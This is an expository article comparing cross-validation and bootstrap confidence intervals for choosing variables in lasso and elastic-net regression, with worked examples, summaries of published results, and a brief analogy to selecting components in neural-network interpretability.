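# Bootstrap confidence intervals in place of cross-validation for choosing variables and internal model features

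## What is being chosen, and what do cross-validation and the bootstrap each tell you?

Variable selection means deciding which of many measured quantities matter for an outcome. A psychiatrist might want to know which of dozens of brain-connectivity measures are related to volunteers' scores on an impulsiveness questionnaire. A cancer researcher might have measured the activity of six thousand genes in only a hundred patients. Most of the candidates probably have nothing to do with the outcome, but with thousands of them, some will look useful by chance.

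Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained neural network does by analysing its internal computations, faces a similar problem. A researcher picks one behaviour, such as a language model's tendency to complete a span of years with an end date later than the start date, and asks which internal parts the model relies on to produce it. Again there are many candidates, presumably only a few of them matter, and the evidence is a finite sample of prompts.

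The usual way to choose predictors in penalized regression is to tune the penalty by cross-validation, so that the model predicts held-out data well, and then keep the predictors that remain in the tuned model. *Bootstrap Enhanced Penalized Regression for Variable Selection with Neuroimaging Data* (Abram, Helwig and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes refitting the same penalized model on many resampled copies of the data, using the refits to compute an interval for each predictor's coefficient, and keeping a predictor only if its interval excludes zero.

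### The linear model and its penalties

For person i, with outcome yᵢ and p measured predictors, the linear model is

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₚxᵢₚ + εᵢ

Each coefficient β gives the change in the outcome per unit of its predictor, with the other predictors held fixed, and ε is noise. A useless predictor has a true coefficient of zero. Least squares, the classical method, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between observed and fitted outcomes. It almost never returns a coefficient of exactly zero, so it doesn't select variables by itself. It also fits noise when there are nearly as many predictors as people, and its coefficients vary widely between samples when the predictors are highly correlated.

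Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, dealt with both troubles by charging the model for the size of its coefficients. In the scaling that Wu and Wang (2019), in *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression*, use, the lasso minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where n is the number of observations. The first term is least squares. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its price.

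A larger λ generally leaves fewer variables in the model. When the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, the lasso handles each one separately. It moves the least squares coefficient b towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if b is within λ of zero. Suppose three predictors have b equal to 0.50, 0.20 and −0.08. At λ = 0.10 the lasso coefficients are 0.40, 0.10 and 0, so two variables remain. At λ = 0.30 they are 0.20, 0 and 0, and at λ = 0.50 all three are zero. When predictors are correlated, the calculation is more complicated and a variable can occasionally re-enter as λ rises.

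The penalty can set coefficients to exactly zero because it uses their absolute values. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the sum of squared coefficients. Close to zero, a squared penalty is almost nothing, so ridge shrinks every coefficient but removes practically none. An absolute-value penalty grows by λ per unit from the first step away from zero, and a weak predictor doesn't improve the fit enough to offset that, so its coefficient stays at zero.

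The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, introduced, mixes the two penalties. With a weight w between 0 and 1, a common form replaces the lasso's penalty by

λ [ w Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − w) Σⱼ βⱼ² ]

so that w = 1 is the lasso and w = 0 is ridge. (Papers usually call the weight α. In Abram and colleagues' notation α = 1 means the lasso, while in Zou and Hastie's it means ridge.) The point of the mixture is correlated predictors. Given a group of near-duplicates, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, with little to decide which one. In the extreme case of two identical columns, Zou and Hastie showed that the lasso has no unique solution at all, whereas the elastic net gives both columns the same coefficient. Strongly correlated predictors therefore tend to enter or leave together.

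### Cross-validation

None of this fixes λ. The standard way to choose it is k-fold cross-validation:

1. Split the observations at random into k parts, or folds, of roughly equal size. Five and ten are the usual choices.
2. For one candidate λ, fit the model on all folds but one and record its squared prediction errors on the fold left out.
3. Repeat until every fold has been left out once, and average the errors.
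4. Do the same for every λ on a grid, take the λ with the lowest average error, and refit on all the data.

A popular variant, the one-standard-error rule, selects the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. This gives a sparser model with slightly lower estimated accuracy.

For least squares, cross-validation estimates the average prediction error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, so it is slightly wrong to read the result as the error of the model about to go into use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved this in *Cross-validation* for a linear model with normal noise of constant variance. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, and the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients. Residuals and coefficients are independent once the predictors are fixed, so a training set whose noise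 happens to produce a worse model does not tend to produce a higher error estimate.

The usual formula also underestimates the noise in the cross-validation score, because the folds share most of their training data and their errors are correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated a lasso-type classifier with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Their 90% confidence intervals for its error missed the true value 31% of the time, rather than 10%.

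Either way, the quantity being estimated is the error of a whole model. Cross-validation gives one error estimate for each λ. The chosen λ determines which variables are selected, but cross-validation doesn't estimate how many of them are useless.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap addresses a different question: how much would this result have varied if the data had come out differently? Normally that would take many fresh datasets. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, replaced them with resamples of the one dataset in hand:

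1. Treat the n observations as if they were the whole population.
2. Draw n of them at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run the full analysis on this resample and record the result.
4. Repeat many times. The spread of the recorded results approximates the spread across fresh datasets.

A single resample contains about 63% of the original observations. Pirinen (2021), in *HDS 7. Bootstrap and inference for penalized regression*, tests the bootstrap on a true correlation of 0.8, using simulated datasets of 100 observations. One dataset gave an estimate of 0.764 and a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.672 to 0.835, close to the interval from the textbook formula. Over 2,000 datasets, such intervals contained the true value 93.4% of the time, a little under the nominal 95%. Resampling measures the uncertainty in an estimate but can't reduce it,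 so it did not move the estimate of 0.764 closer to 0.8.

The bootstrap shows how easily the lasso's list of selected variables can change. Pirinen fitted a lasso to Boston house prices with 13 predictors, choosing λ by the one-standard-error rule, and the fit dropped four of them. He then repeated the whole analysis, including the tuning, on 500 resamples. A variable's inclusion frequency is the share of resamples in which it is selected. The property tax rate, which the original fit had dropped, and a zoning variable, which it had kept, both had inclusion frequencies of about 40%, so by this measure they were about equally doubtful. Three other predictors, including the number of rooms, were selected in every resample.

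The same refits also yield intervals. An example in Tibshirani's original lasso paper predicts the level of prostate-specific antigen in men awaiting surgery from eight clinical measures. Tibshirani set the penalty with a shortcut version of cross-validation, and the lasso kept cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles. He then computed 200 bootstrap values of each coefficient at the same penalty. The middle 90% of these values excluded zero only for cancer volume and vesicle invasion. The two rules therefore disagree about prostate weight, and nobody can tell from those data which is right.

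Such intervals call for caution because, as Pirinen notes, the bootstrap works best when an estimate is unbiased and its sampling distribution is symmetric. Lasso coefficients meet neither condition, since the penalty shrinks them towards zero and often makes them exactly zero.

Cross-validation and the bootstrap differ more in what they are used to estimate than in technique. In variable selection, people mostly use cross-validation to estimate prediction error and the bootstrap to estimate sampling variation. Efron also used the bootstrap to estimate a classifier's error rate, and in his two examples it did better than leave-one-out cross-validation.

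### Counting the mistakes

A selection rule's type I error rate is the probability that it selects a variable that has no effect, and its power is the probability that it selects a variable that does have an effect. If a rule tests 1,000 useless predictors at the 5% level, it will select about 50 of them even when it works correctly, because the 5% error rate applies to each variable.

Two other error rates describe the whole list. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false selection. With 1,000 independent tests it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically 1. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate as a target for control. This is the expected share of selections that are false, counted as zero when the list is empty. In this example it is also practically 1, because every variable that passes is a false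 selection.

The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate differ once some effects are real. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki simulate 1,000 variables, of which 100 have a real but weak effect, each explaining 1% of the variance in its outcome, and apply three rules to the same results. The first tests every variable at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which holds the family-wise error rate at 5% or below. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a threshold that loosens as more variables pass, which holds the false discovery rate at 5% or below when the tests are independent.

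| Rule | Variables selected | False selections | Real effects found (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable at 5% | 139 | 49 | 90 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 66 | 2 | 64 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 27 | 0 | 27 |

In this simulation, a 5% error rate per variable produces a list in which 35% of the selected variables are false positives, and the strictest rule misses 73 of the 100 real effects. The term "error rate" is therefore ambiguous unless the type is specified. The simulation is also easier than most real problems because its tests are independent and every variable has a valid p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the variable had no effect. Abram and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no established method gave accurate p-values for lasso or elastic net coefficients, and they intended their bootstrap interval to fill that gap.

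### The parts of a network

Inside a neural network, the candidates are components, which are any parts a researcher can select. A component can be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), a connection between two such parts, or a feature direction (a particular combination of neuron activities). An attribution score estimates how much the model's output changes when a component's activation, the value it produces on a given prompt, is swapped for another. The exact formula depends on the output measured and the replacement used. A circuit is the small connected set of components that a researcher selects for a behaviour, and its faithfulness is how closely the model reproduces that behaviour when only the circuit is left intact.

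Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to select. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Those features can serve as the candidates for selection instead.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes the search for a circuit in terms familiar from regression. The method scores every component on every prompt, averages the scores over a sample of prompts, and applies a selection rule to the averages. The prompts correspond to observations and the average scores to coefficients. A geneticist can rarely switch off a gene in a patient to see what happens, but a researcher with access to a model can replace an activation and compute the exact effect for a given prompt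 and replacement. The statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and replacements.

### Four things to want from a selection

People who select variables or components tend to want four things from the resulting list, which are easy to confuse. They want it to predict well, to be repeatable (a fresh sample would give much the same list), to have an error rate controlled at a level fixed beforehand, and to be true, in the sense that the selected items are the ones that matter.

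A list can have any one of these virtues and lack others. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) trained a prediction algorithm on the activity of 6,033 genes to tell prostate cancer patients from healthy men. It used 348 of the genes and got 50 of 51 test cases right. When he removed all 348 and trained it again, it got all 51 right, so accurate prediction did not single out any particular set of genes. Repeatability is even easier to achieve, since a rule that always selects the first ten columns of the spreadsheet is perfectly repeatable. A rule that never selects anything has a type I error rate of zero but no power. Truth is the hardest of the four to check because the true effects are usually known only in simulations, where the investigator sets them.

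## Why can tuning for prediction choose the wrong variables?

Raising the penalty λ shrinks the coefficients of the real variables further below their true size, while lowering it lets in more useless variables, each of which adds a little noise to the predictions. The λ with the lowest prediction error usually lets in some useless variables, because a useless variable with a tiny coefficient adds very little error.

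### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its figures are direct calculations from the normal distribution rather than results from a published study.

Suppose there are 400 observations and 100 predictors, all standardised and exactly uncorrelated. Five predictors have a true coefficient of 0.25 and the other 95 have no effect. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so each least squares coefficient b has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. When predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso drops each one whose b is within λ of zero, so choosing λ amounts to choosing the threshold of a significance test.

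Write t for λ/0.05, the threshold in standard errors, Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density. In units of the squared standard error, the expected squared error of a lasso coefficient is

- 2[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)] for a useless variable
- very nearly 1 + t² for a real one, where the 1 is ordinary sampling error and the t² comes from shrinkage.

The second expression is accurate here because the real effects lie five standard errors from zero, so a moderate threshold almost never removes them. Adding up 95 useless variables and five real ones gives

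E(t) = 190[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)] + 5(1 + t²)

The derivative is zero at the minimum, so 38[φ(t) − tΦ(−t)] = t. Solving this numerically gives a best threshold of about 1.40 standard errors, or λ = 0.070. A useless variable passes this threshold with probability 2Φ(−1.40), about 16%, so about 15 of the 95 useless variables are selected. They make up three quarters of the roughly 20 variables selected.

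The table compares this λ with two thresholds that come from error rates. The last column is the expected sum of squared coefficient errors. For predictors like these, and ignoring the intercept, it also equals the prediction error on new cases minus the noise variance of 1.

| Lasso threshold λ | In standard errors | Useless variables kept (of 95) | Real effects kept (of 5) | Extra prediction error |
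|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0.250 |
| 0.070 (best prediction) | 1.40 | 15 | 5.00 | 0.051 |
| 0.098 (5% test per variable) | 1.96 | 4.75 | 4.99 | 0.064 |
| 0.174 (Bonferroni, 5% over 100 tests) | 3.48 | 0.05 | 4.68 | 0.160 |

Raising the lasso penalty from 0.070 to 0.098 removes about ten false selections and almost no real variables, but makes predictions slightly worse. The error from useless variables falls from 5.6 to 1.2 squared standard errors, while the error from the five real variables rises from 14.8 to 24.2 because the lasso shrinks them more. The Bonferroni threshold selects almost no useless variables and has about 94% power to detect each real effect, but it triples the extra prediction error.

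Most of that loss comes from shrinkage rather than from the strict selection. If the analyst used the Bonferroni threshold only to pick variables and then kept their least squares coefficients, the extra prediction error would be about 0.031, lower than for any lasso fit in the table. The lasso does badly here because λ alone controls both which variables stay and how far their coefficients shrink. But the advantage of the Bonferroni approach depends on strong effects. If the real coefficients were half as large, the test would detect only about one in six of them, and its predictions would be worse than the lasso's.

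### More data does not solve the problem

The solution t = 1.40 does not depend on the number of observations. With 40,000 observations, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the best λ to about 0.007, but the model still includes about 15 useless variables. Their coefficients are smaller than before, which improves the predictions without making the list of variables any more accurate.

Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, proved a general version of this. They tuned the lasso with the λ that minimises the true squared error for the dataset in hand, which cross-validation can only approximate. With d uncorrelated predictors of which exactly one has an effect, this λ selects the right model with probability 1/(2d), or 5% for ten predictors.

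If least squares underestimates the real coefficient, any shrinkage makes the estimate worse, and the best λ is too small to remove all the useless variables. If least squares overestimates it, some shrinkage helps, and the ideal amount equals the overestimate. That much shrinkage removes every useless variable only if the overestimate is larger than all of their coefficients, which are nonzero only by chance. An overestimate has probability 1/2, and the real variable has the largest error of the d variables with probability 1/d.

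There is no such simple formula when several effects are real, but Leng and colleagues showed that, for uncorrelated predictors, the probability of selecting the right model stays below a constant smaller than 1 however large the sample is. In their simulations with two and four predictors, correlations from 0 to 0.9, and samples of 40, 400 and 4,000, the lasso found exactly the right model in 9% to 27% of runs. With 4,000 observations, it still did so in only 15% to 24%. The tuning nevertheless served its purpose, since the lasso's average squared error in the same simulations was between 46% and 67% of that of least squares.

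The result is worse when the number of candidates grows with the sample. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) uses the lasso to find which variables in a large network are directly related, by regressing each variable on all the others. In one simple example, a variable has a single true neighbour and everything else is independent noise. Under the prediction-optimal penalty, the probability of selecting the wrong set of neighbours tends to 1, and many noise variables enter.

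Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved that the lasso can still recover the right set of variables, with probability tending to 1 as the sample size n grows, if its penalty is larger than the prediction-optimal one. This penalty has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n. They proposed choosing it to limit the probability of falsely joining separate parts of the network, rather than to minimize prediction error.

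Their proof also assumes that the real effects are few and not too weak, and that the real variables don't match a useless one too closely. The match is measured by regressing the useless variable on the real ones, multiplying each coefficient by the sign (+1 or -1) of the corresponding real effect, and adding up the results. The total must be below 1 in absolute value. If it isn't, a larger penalty won't correct the selection.

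### Sometimes no penalty gives a clean list

In the worked example, a good λ exists but prediction tuning misses it. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) studies a harder case. The lasso path is the sequence of fits produced as λ falls from a very large value towards zero and variables enter the model. If every real variable entered before any useless one, some λ on the path would select exactly the real variables.

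In one simulation with 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, 200 predictors had a coefficient of 4, which is a very large effect against noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking the variables by their least squares coefficients puts all 200 real ones first with probability practically 1. On the lasso path, the first useless variable entered after only 32 of the real ones on average, and always before 44% of them had entered. By the time the last real variable entered, between 22 and 54 useless ones had already entered.

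Su and colleagues attribute this to what they call shrinkage noise. While λ is large, the coefficients of the selected real variables are far too small, and much of their effect stays in the residuals. When there are many real variables, these leftover effects together behave like noise, even if the data contain none. Even independent predictors have small chance correlations in a finite sample, so a few useless ones correlate with the leftover effects strongly enough to enter the model. The worked example avoids this because its predictors are exactly uncorrelated in the sample.

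Su and colleagues proved this observation for cases where the real variables make up a fixed fraction of all candidates and the predictors are independent and normally distributed. Their theorem gives the smallest possible share of false selections at each level of power. No rule for choosing λ from the data can get below that limit, and stronger effects don't change it. A method without shrinkage might do better. They also proved that penalizing the number of variables, rather than the size of their coefficients, can separate real from useless variables in the same setting if the effects are strong, though fitting such a model may require searching an impractically large number of subsets.

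The theorem is less of a concern when few predictors have real effects. With 1,000 observations, 1,000 predictors and very strong effects, the lasso selected all the real variables before any useless one when only a handful of the predictors had real effects. Early false selections became pronounced once there were more than about 72 real effects. But in a simulation with 18 strong effects, 1,000 predictors and 250 observations, an average of 13% of selections were false by the time all 18 real variables were included.

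### Repairs that keep cross-validation

The one-standard-error rule is the easiest repair, since most software already offers it, and it makes a big difference in the worked example. The rule allows the prediction error to rise one standard error above its minimum. The average of 400 squared prediction errors has a standard error of roughly 0.074, so the rule allows an extra prediction error of up to about 0.125. This raises λ to around 0.15, where the model includes about 0.24 useless variables on average and has a 98% chance of keeping each real one.

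That is a good result, but the 0.24 follows from the size of the standard error, which depends on the noise in the cross-validation score rather than on any chosen limit on false selections. The standard error can also be badly off because the folds' errors are correlated. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) shows that the usual formula is justified in large samples if the fitted model approaches the truth fast enough, as simple models do. In its simulations, though, the formula's estimate was sometimes 50% to 100% too high or too low, and it could still be off by 40% with ten folds and independent predictors. In the worked example, a 40% error would put the expected number of false selections anywhere from 0.06 to 0.9.

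The same simulations support using the rule as a rough correction. It usually selected variables better than the plain minimum when few effects were real, but it often predicted worse.

Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, looked more closely at why cross-validation favours models that are too large. His simplest case has an outcome that is pure noise around a true mean of zero, and two candidate models. One always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average of the training data. The first is always better. On the test data, the error of the second minus the error of the first is

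m² − 2me

where m is the training average and e is the average of the test data. The term m² is the true disadvantage of the larger model and 2me is luck. Both shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, so luck never becomes negligible. For a single split with four fifths of the data used for training, the formula implies that cross-validation picks the wrong model about 42% of the time at any sample size. Using several folds doesn't bring the probability down to zero either.

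Lei's method treats the lowest cross-validation score as one of several that may be equally good:

1. For each candidate λ, record how much worse or better it predicted every held-out observation than each rival λ did.
2. Test the hypothesis that no rival has a lower expected error. The test statistic is the largest average disadvantage, measured in standard errors. Its reference distribution comes from a form of bootstrap that multiplies the recorded differences by random weights.
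3. Keep every λ that the test does not reject at the 5% level.
4. From those, choose the largest.

This test has a firmer basis than the one-standard-error rule because it uses the differences between two models' errors on the same observations, which are much less noisy than either model's error. Lei proved that the smallest model the test does not reject is the right one with probability tending to 1 if the test's significance level falls slowly to zero as the sample grows. The proof assumes a fixed number of variables and least-squares fits, so it does not extend to the lasso. In simulations with 16 candidate subsets, the method did worse than its competitors at 40 observations, often leaving out real variables, but selected the right subset every time once there were 320. Plain cross-validation did not improve with sample size.

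Lei's evidence for the lasso concerns prediction accuracy and model size. With 200 predictors and 200 observations, his method predicted about as well as ordinary cross-validation while using fewer variables. The result was similar on data from 442 diabetes patients with 64 predictors, where the one-standard-error rule chose an even smaller model but predicted slightly less accurately. The 5% in Lei's procedure is the probability of discarding the λ that predicts best, not the probability of selecting a useless variable. Lei describes minimising prediction error and finding the true model as very different goals.

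As an alternative, Leng and colleagues suggested tuning λ for prediction as usual and then testing which of the remaining nonzero coefficients are small enough to set to zero. A bootstrap interval for each coefficient is one way to run that test.

### When cross-validation keeps nothing

Tuning for prediction can also fail by selecting no variables at all. In *Beyond binary*, Velusamy, Dange and colleagues (2026) studied patients with oral cancer that had grown into or around nerves, to find which features of the nerve invasion and the tumour were related to recurrence or death. They fitted a lasso for survival times with eight candidate variables, using complete data on 30 patients, 11 of whom had a recurrence or died. Five-fold cross-validation chose a penalty at which every coefficient was zero.

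As a statement about prediction this may well be right. With 11 events, a model that ignores all eight variables could easily predict new patients better than one that estimates any of their effects. It is no evidence that the variables are useless, since real effects of moderate size would often give the same result. (Small samples are not the only cause. Cross-validation can also over-penalise when a few real effects sit among, say, 20,000 useless variants.)

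Velusamy and colleagues had expected the selection to be unstable and relied instead on inclusion frequencies from 500 bootstrap resamples. They called a variable stable if the lasso selected it in at least half of them. Three variables met this threshold: a large invaded nerve (64.8%), tumour in blood or lymph vessels (55.0%) and the most aggressive pattern of tumour growth (53.2%). Invasion of more than one nerve was selected in 249 resamples (49.8%), one short of the cut-off, and could easily have reached it in a second set of 500.

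More resamples would settle that kind of doubt, but they would not add patients. A typical resample contains only about seven of the 11 distinct events, some more than once. The 50% cut-off also does not correspond to any known error rate. A useless variable's inclusion frequency depends on the penalty, and Velusamy and colleagues do not report how they set λ in each resample. They could have estimated that frequency by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and repeating the whole analysis.

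Two details of the study suggest particular caution. The definition of a large nerve, more than 429 micrometres across, came from a search for the cut-point that best separated the outcomes of these same patients. Every resample used that cut-point, which favoured the variable's selection. Inclusion frequency also measures how often a variable is selected, regardless of the sign of its coefficient. When the three stable variables were put into one model, the aggressive growth pattern appeared to protect patients, with an estimated 69% reduction in risk and an interval too wide to rule out no effect.

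Velusamy and colleagues also built a score from five features of the nerve invasion. Its concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients that it ranks in the right order, was 0.68 in the original data but 0.32 after a bootstrap correction for overfitting, which is worse than guessing. The score uses the same patients as the lasso and some of the same variables, though it is not the lasso's selection. The frequencies are best read as a ranking of what to measure in a larger study. Velusamy and colleagues call the work exploratory and ask for validation elsewhere.

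### What cross-validation is still good for

Cross-validation is still suitable for judging predictions. Wu and Wang cite a proof that a lasso tuned by cross-validation estimates the coefficients almost as accurately as possible, within a factor that grows very slowly with the number of variables and observations. If the aim is to forecast an outcome and nobody will interpret the list of selected variables, including 15 useless ones with tiny coefficients does little harm.

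Cross-validation can even be used to assess individual variables when the question is about prediction. Guan and Tibshirani (2018), in *Post model-fitting exploration via a "Next-Door" analysis*, remove each selected variable in turn, refit the lasso on all the others at the same λ, and test whether the prediction error rises. The minimum cross-validation error is too optimistic because it is picked as the lowest of many, and their test corrects for this. They call a variable indispensable if the model predicts worse without it.

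They applied this to a prostate cancer dataset with 67 men for fitting and 30 for testing. The lasso kept seven of eight predictors. Removing cancer volume raised the cross-validation error from 0.61 to 0.90 and the error on the test patients from 0.51 to 0.87. No other variable was indispensable. The lasso selected prostate weight in all 50 of their bootstrap samples, and its coefficient was clearly different from zero in a separate test. Yet removing it raised the cross-validation error only to 0.65, and the error on the test patients fell slightly, to 0.49. The remaining predictors could largely make up for its absence, so a variable can be selected every time and still be unnecessary for prediction.

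## How does a bootstrap interval decide which variables to keep?

Refitting a penalized regression on resampled data gives each predictor one coefficient per resample, and many of these are exactly zero. Under each of the three rules below, the researcher decides whether to keep a predictor by counting resamples. The rules differ in which resamples count toward the total and how high the total must be.

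### Bolasso

The strictest rule comes from Bach (2008), in *Bolasso*:

1. Fix a value of λ.
2. Draw m resamples of the n observations, with replacement. Bach mostly used 128.
3. Fit the lasso to each resample at that λ and note which coefficients are not zero.
4. Keep only the variables with a nonzero coefficient in all m fits.
5. Estimate the coefficients of those variables by ordinary least squares on the original data.

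The reason this should work depends on how fast λ shrinks as the sample grows. The standard error of a coefficient shrinks like 1/√n. If λ shrinks faster than that, the penalty becomes negligible next to the noise and the lasso keeps every variable. If λ shrinks more slowly, the lasso finds the right variables only when no useless variable matches the real ones too closely, a condition Meinshausen and Bühlmann also needed.

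Bach studied the case in between, where λ is proportional to 1/√n. With enough data, a real effect is many times larger than λ, and the probability that the lasso misses it falls exponentially with n. A useless variable's coefficient shrinks at the same rate as λ, so its probability of selection converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

In the worked example, tuning for prediction put the lasso in this position. The best λ was 1.40/√n, and at that value the lasso kept practically every real variable and kept each useless one with probability 16%. Suppose a researcher could collect three fresh datasets and keep only the variables that the lasso selects in all three. A useless variable would pass with probability 0.16³, about 0.4%, so the 95 useless variables would produce 0.4 false selections on average instead of 15. A λ that is too small for a single fit can therefore be large enough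 for an intersection. Bach also proved that the intersection doesn't need the condition about close matches.

Resamples are a weaker substitute for fresh datasets because they share the accidents of the original. If a useless variable's least squares coefficient happens to lie three standard errors from zero, the resampled coefficients scatter around that value rather than around zero, and the lasso selects the variable in roughly 95% of resamples. It is still very unlikely to survive 128 of them. Bach's upper bound on the probability of ending up with the wrong set is

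m A₁ e^(−A₂n) + A₃ (log n)/√n + A₄ (log m)/m

where the A's are positive constants that depend on the true model. The term with A₁ covers the chance that some resample misses a real variable, so it grows with m. The term with A₄ falls as m grows, since more resamples give a useless variable more chances to drop out. No number of resamples reduces the term with A₃, only more data. The whole bound goes to zero if log m increases with n, but more slowly than n does.

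The proof assumes a fixed number of variables, and nobody knows the constants in the bound for a real dataset. The bound therefore doesn't give the error rate for that dataset, and Bolasso has no setting to control it.

Using more resamples also makes this rule stricter, whereas it usually only improves precision. By a normal approximation, a variable in the worked example needs a least squares coefficient about 3.95 standard errors from zero to have an even chance of being kept with 128 resamples, and about 5.0 with 5,000. The real effects in that example are five standard errors in size, so Bolasso with 5,000 resamples would lose about half of them.

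One of Bach's simulations had 1,000 observations and 16 variables, eight of which affected the outcome. An irrelevant variable was too closely correlated with those eight, and the lasso did not reliably select the right variables at any λ. Bolasso did so over a range of λ. However, the noise was very low. Its standard deviation was a tenth of the signal's, so the predictors explained about 99% of the outcome's variance (an R² of 0.99).

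Bach also compared prediction errors on four real datasets, this time choosing λ by cross-validation. Bolasso had a somewhat lower average error than the lasso on three of them, but on the fourth, Imports, its error was 20.7 and the lasso's was 7.8. A softer version, which keeps variables selected in at least 90% of resamples, reduced Bolasso's error there to 8.2. Keeping only the variables selected in every resample had evidently removed some that were needed for accurate prediction.

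### The inclusion-frequency rule

Bunea, She and colleagues (2011), in *Penalized least squares regression methods and applications to neuroimaging*, wanted a measure of uncertainty for each selected variable. They were predicting cognitive performance from brain measurements and clinical history, with more predictors than participants. As Abram and colleagues summarise it, their procedure has four steps:

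1. For each candidate penalty, fit the lasso or elastic net, then refit the selected variables by least squares to undo the shrinkage.
2. Choose the penalty by k-fold cross-validation.
3. Repeat both steps on every resample.
4. Compute each variable's inclusion frequency and keep the variables above a threshold.

Bunea and colleagues set the threshold at 50% so as "not to miss any possibly relevant predictors", and pointed out that the user has to choose it. A low threshold makes sense for a first screen, when missing a relevant variable is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, but less sense if the next step is an expensive replication study.

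In the worked example, with λ held fixed, the 50% rule would change almost nothing. The resampled coefficients scatter roughly symmetrically around the original least squares coefficient, so more than half of them lie beyond λ if the original one does. The original lasso fit selects a variable under the same condition, so the rule would keep the same five real variables and 15 or so useless ones. The selection frequencies would still be useful for ranking the variables.

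Bunea and colleagues also interpret the frequency in Bayesian terms, as the probability that the variable belongs in the model, given the data. This interpretation treats the lasso penalty as a Laplace prior, a belief about the coefficients that peaks sharply at zero. Abram and colleagues object that nothing in real brain data supports that prior. The interpretation is also hard to take literally, because a Laplace prior is continuous and so gives zero probability to a coefficient of exactly zero.

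### The quantile rule

Abram and colleagues kept the resampling but changed the decision at the end. Write 1 − α for the threshold, so that α = 0.05 gives a 95% interval. (This α is unrelated to the elastic net's mixing weight, w.) Their rule is as follows:

1. Fix w, and draw a resample of the n people.
2. Choose λ by five-fold cross-validation within that resample.
3. Fit the elastic net at that λ and record every coefficient, including the zeros.
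4. Repeat 5,000 times.
5. For each predictor, find the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of its 5,000 coefficients. At 95%, these are the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.
6. Keep the predictor if zero lies outside the interval between them.
7. Refit the kept predictors by least squares on the original data to get their final coefficients.

Step 2 still runs cross-validation 5,000 times to set the penalty. The interval replaces cross-validation only in the final decision about which predictors to keep. Anyone who uses the quantile rule in this form is therefore still tuning the penalty for prediction.

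Tuning inside a resample is also a problem because the same person often appears more than once, and the copies can fall into different folds. With five folds, about 55% of the held-out entries have a copy in the training data. A model that overfits those people then scores too well on their held-out copies, so the chosen λ is probably too small and each fit keeps more useless variables than it should. Bunea and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness.

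### The quantile rule never keeps more variables

Abram and colleagues proved that the quantile rule never keeps more variables than the inclusion-frequency rule when both use the same threshold, 1 − α.

If the quantile rule keeps a variable, the inclusion-frequency rule keeps it too. Suppose the variable's interval lies above zero. Its lower end, the α/2 quantile of the coefficients, is then positive, so at most a share α/2 of the coefficients are zero or negative. At least 1 − α/2 of them are positive, so the inclusion frequency is at least 1 − α/2, which is above the rule's threshold of 1 − α. If the interval lies below zero, the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

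Every variable that passes the quantile rule thus also passes the inclusion-frequency rule, which is slightly more than the theorem states. The second half of Abram and colleagues' proof shows that a variable that fails the inclusion-frequency rule also fails the quantile rule, which is logically the same statement.

### Only the signs matter

The proof also shows that, apart from ties at the boundary, zero lies outside the interval if and only if at least a share 1 − α/2 of the coefficients have the same sign. With 5,000 resamples and a 95% interval, the rule keeps a variable when at least 4,875 of its coefficients are positive or at least 4,875 are negative. This is an inclusion-frequency rule with a cut-off of 97.5% instead of 95% and a requirement that the signs agree.

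This conflicts with how Abram and colleagues describe the rule. They criticise the inclusion frequency for recording only whether each coefficient is zero, and offer the quantiles as a way to use its magnitude as well. Magnitude does affect the ends of the interval, but not which variables are kept, so replacing every positive coefficient with 1 and every negative one with −1 would leave the selection unchanged.

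Suppose one predictor has a coefficient of 0.001 in 4,900 resamples and zero in the other 100. The 95% quantile rule keeps it because 98% of its coefficients are positive. Suppose another has a coefficient of 0.5 in 4,800 resamples and zero in the other 200. The rule drops this one because only 96% of its coefficients are positive, even though its typical coefficient is 500 times larger.

Magnitude matters indirectly, because a coefficient that is large compared with its sampling error will rarely fall to zero or change sign. But that raises the inclusion frequency in the same way. A rule that used magnitude directly might require the whole interval to lie beyond the smallest effect that matters.

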